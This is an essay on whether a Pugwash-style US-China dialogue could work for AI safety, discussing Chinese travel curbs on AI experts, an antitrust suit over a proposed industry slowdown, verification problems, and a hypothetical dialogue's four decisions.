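A Chinese AI expert may need the government's permission to attend a meeting abroad. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026) summarises reporting by Bloomberg, whose sources said that Beijing had restricted foreign travel by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. By late September, officials were telling some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the same story, adds that China already limited travel by university researchers and nuclear scientists.

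The Chinese government seems to be worried mainly about losing technology and talent. Its concern grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI firm, for $2 billion, which Beijing later made Meta undo. Nothing in these reports suggests that officials had safety meetings in mind, but engineers who need a permit to go on holiday presumably also need one to attend a conference.

Under broader rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, China's government can stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security". It can also keep people who did something illegal abroad in the country for six months to three years after they return. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says that officials can easily adjust what such terms mean. A participant therefore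 can't be sure which remarks at a foreign meeting would be safe.

The Chinese government can influence who speaks at the AI dialogues without choosing a delegation. If it lets one professor travel and keeps another at home, the organisers see only the first and may think they chose him. This is less direct control than giving delegates written instructions, as the Soviet government did for Pugwash. No such instructions for the AI dialogues have come to light, but the Soviet ones stayed secret for decades.

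Holding the meetings in China, as the International Dialogues have done twice, avoids the travel problem. It also lets Chinese company staff attend without asking permission to leave the country. But the hosts can then influence the guest list in other ways, and an American of Chinese origin may worry about how the FBI will interpret the trip.

Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust the Americans. Washington has restricted Chinese access to AI technology, so when an American proposes that everyone slow down for safety, a Chinese listener may suspect another attempt to hold China back. Public statements by Americans give further grounds for suspicion. A former American official has recommended talks as a way to find Chinese weaknesses and "exploit" them, and Trump, as Lonergan notes, has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in a New York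 Times newsletter by Tobin that each country fears that if it slows down, the other will "zoom ahead". He did not expect this suspicion to go away.

The two sides may also mean different things by "safety". Lonergan writes that China sees AI as a risk to the ruling party's own security as well as to international security. An American could sign a statement about keeping AI under control with cyberattacks in mind, while a Chinese official took it to cover chatbots that criticise the party as well.

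### The slowdown lawsuit

AI companies are suspected of supporting restraint in order to make money, a suspicion that hardly arose at Pugwash. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down so that safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the rivals had made an illegal deal that would leave customers with worse products for their money.

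In Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies decide how safe it should be. He shares the companies' stated fear but does not trust them to deal with it together. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to restrain themselves, which the complaint calls a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

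Four executives making similar public statements on one day is weak evidence of a deal, because each may have thought that agreeing was right or at least good publicity. But the plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, which acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the statement asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development. The signatories saw the pressure as the reason they needed government help, while the plaintiffs see it as a sign that competition was working.

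Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked Washington for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one, which probably made them harder to defend legally. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

Whatever the court decides, the suit makes it riskier for staff of rival companies to discuss delays in private. The non-attribution rule protects a former official who suggests an unpopular idea, but it looks much worse when the participants sell competing products.

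### Pugwash as a model for AI

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the International Dialogues directly with Pugwash. It credits the conferences with helping to bring about the partial test ban, the treaties on missile defence and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. It presents the AI dialogues as a similarly urgent exchange in a period of rivalry with China. The article gives Pugwash generous credit for these treaties, about as much as Mikhail Millionshchikov did when he needed his funding renewed.

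Others have proposed parts of the same idea without using the name. In May 2026, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* asked the two presidents to let leading scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the governments themselves share research and define urgent safety concerns. Sanders's proposal is closer to Pugwash because it relies on scientists, though the Pugwash scientists did not wait for permission.

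One objection to the Pugwash comparison is that private companies now hold much of the important knowledge. In 1960 the American government owned the bombs and missiles, and Jerome Wiesner could learn about them by advising it. A professor who advises the government on AI today may not know what a company's newest model can do, and the officials may not either. The International Dialogues have responded by inviting a few company researchers, but these researchers cannot speak for their employers.

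How much confidential information participants need depends on the subject. It took hardly any to argue that missile defences encourage the other side to build more missiles, and it takes hardly any to argue that a person should decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. But a group that wanted to say which AI models are too dangerous to release would need test results that only the AI companies have.

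Company leaders may at least be willing to talk. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs*, a policy brief on unofficial dialogues, found that senior people at several American AI companies had repeatedly warned of catastrophe, but it gave fewer examples from China. Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese partner in the Brookings talks, has since published an article saying that laboratory leaders in both countries are speaking more openly about the risks.

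Many AI experts also have a financial stake in the outcome. Some Cold War scientists did too, but a treaty, or the lack of one, would rarely have made a physicist with a Pentagon contract rich or poor. An AI researcher with shares in a company might gain or lose a fortune from a rule about releasing models. It can be hard to tell whether such a researcher would benefit from a strict rule, because it may hurt the leading company or protect it from smaller rivals. Asking participants to declare their shareholdings would help, though readers would still have to guess which rules would benefit them.

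AI is also harder to count than missiles. Satellites could detect whether either superpower had built a missile defence site that the 1972 treaty banned. An AI model is a file that people can copy, and its owner can make it more capable after an inspector has tested it. Inspectors could count chips and data centres, but the count would not show whether a data centre was running a hospital's records or software that finds weaknesses in power grids.

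This is a serious objection to copying the missile treaties, but Pugwash also worked on biological weapons, which are hard to count for similar reasons. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample, and much of the equipment has peaceful uses. Governments still agreed to a treaty banning the weapons in 1972, without a system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly went on making them. Someone studying how an unverified limit on AI might fail would learn more from that treaty than from the one on missile defence.

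Finally, American and Chinese researchers hardly need a conference to meet each other. Soviet and Western scientists had barely met for years when they gathered in Nova Scotia in 1957. Li and colleagues found more than 13,000 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 and later held research grants. Students from China earned 17 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, according to Xie and colleagues. A Pugwash for AI would therefore add less than the original did as a way for scientists to meet.

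But this objection is getting weaker. Jia and colleagues found that the share of American life science papers with Chinese co-authors stopped growing around 2019 and then fell, and the new Chinese travel rules are unlikely to reverse the trend in AI. Writing a paper together also differs from discussing what two governments might accept. Most co-authors have never met a minister and would not know whom to tell if a Chinese colleague informally told them something important.

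The comparison with Pugwash holds best for the suspicion of participants. In both periods, critics correctly pointed out that a communist government helped choose one side's speakers, then assumed without much evidence that the Americans were naive or disloyal. The comparison is weakest for AI companies, which have no real counterpart in the Cold War conferences.

### Four decisions for an imaginary dialogue

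Suppose twenty experts, half from the United States and half from China, have met privately for two years to discuss AI that can carry out cyberattacks. Most are professors. Two of the Americans used to work in the White House, and the Chinese co-chair sits on a committee that advises his government. They agree that when a new model is very good at breaking into computers, its developer should give trusted defenders sixty days to use it to find and repair weaknesses before anyone else gets access. Their next meeting is in Singapore, and they have four decisions to make.

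The twenty participants must first decide whether to publish a joint call for the sixty-day rule. The best reason to publish is that each government suspects the other of wanting restraint only for its rivals. If signatories from both countries asked the same of both, that would be some evidence against this suspicion. A published call would also reach legislators and hospital managers whom none of the participants has met and who would have to prepare for the attacks.

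But the two former officials are useful because they can quietly give an idea to people in government, who can then present it as their own. A public appeal would make that harder, because an American official who adopted the rule would seem to be following a group that includes an adviser to Beijing. The Chinese members might also need approval for the wording, which could take months or mean losing the best sentences. The group could instead publish an explanation of how the rule would work and what it would cost, without calling for its adoption. Fewer newspapers would notice, but the former officials could still use the explanation.

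The group also has to decide whether to admit staff from AI companies. Without them, it may have no one who knows whether sixty days is long enough or whether the tests can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Company staff would also have to carry out the rule, and they might spot a loophole that academics had missed.

But their employers would profit from some versions of the rule and lose from others, and other members could not easily tell a technical objection from a commercial one. The membership might also become lopsided, because an engineer from DeepSeek may need Beijing's permission to attend a meeting in Singapore, while an engineer from San Francisco can travel there freely. And if employees of competing companies met in private and then called for everyone to release products later, plaintiffs could use the document against them in court. Company staff could explain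 the testing and leave before the others discussed delays. Making any appeal to governments should also reduce the legal risk, because the plaintiffs of September 2026 accepted that companies may ask for regulation.

Then a donor offers $500,000, enough to cover the whole year. She asks for nothing in return, but she gives heavily to one American party and campaigns against new data centres. The case for taking the money is that the Singapore meeting may not happen without it. Pugwash took Cyrus Eaton's money for the same reason. Every large donor has opinions, and people can allow for hers more easily because she states them openly.

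But members of Congress are already asking the tax authorities to look at groups that oppose data centres, and the donor's name would give them a reason to look at this one. Her gift would also hurt the Chinese members, who would seem to have taken sides in an American election. More cautious foundations might then stay away. The group should probably worry as much about the size of the gift as about the donor's party, since Pugwash's trouble with Eaton began when it let him pay for everything. A gift from her covering a tenth of the budget would be much easier to defend or return.

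A month before the meeting, Chinese police detain one of the American members, a political analyst travelling in Yunnan. The case resembles that of Min Zin, an American analyst whom Chinese authorities detained there on 3 June 2026. Washington said China was holding him improperly, and Beijing said he was suspected of breaking Chinese law.

The group has a strong reason to speak up when a Chinese colleague disappears, because it asks people to talk frankly with those colleagues. Protest need not end the talks, as the US National Academy of Sciences found after Andrei Sakharov's exile.

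The case for public silence is that the Chinese members could not sign a protest without risking their careers, and perhaps their freedom to travel. The group also may not know what the analyst did. A private letter from the Chinese co-chair might help the analyst more than a public statement that makes his release look like a surrender to foreigners. But this argument depends on the letter, so someone has to make sure the co-chair sends it.

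The American members of the group could protest in their own names while the co-chair wrote privately, so nobody would have to pretend that all twenty members agreed. Before deciding, the Americans might ask what they would have wanted from their Chinese colleagues in January 2021, when the US government arrested Gang Chen.
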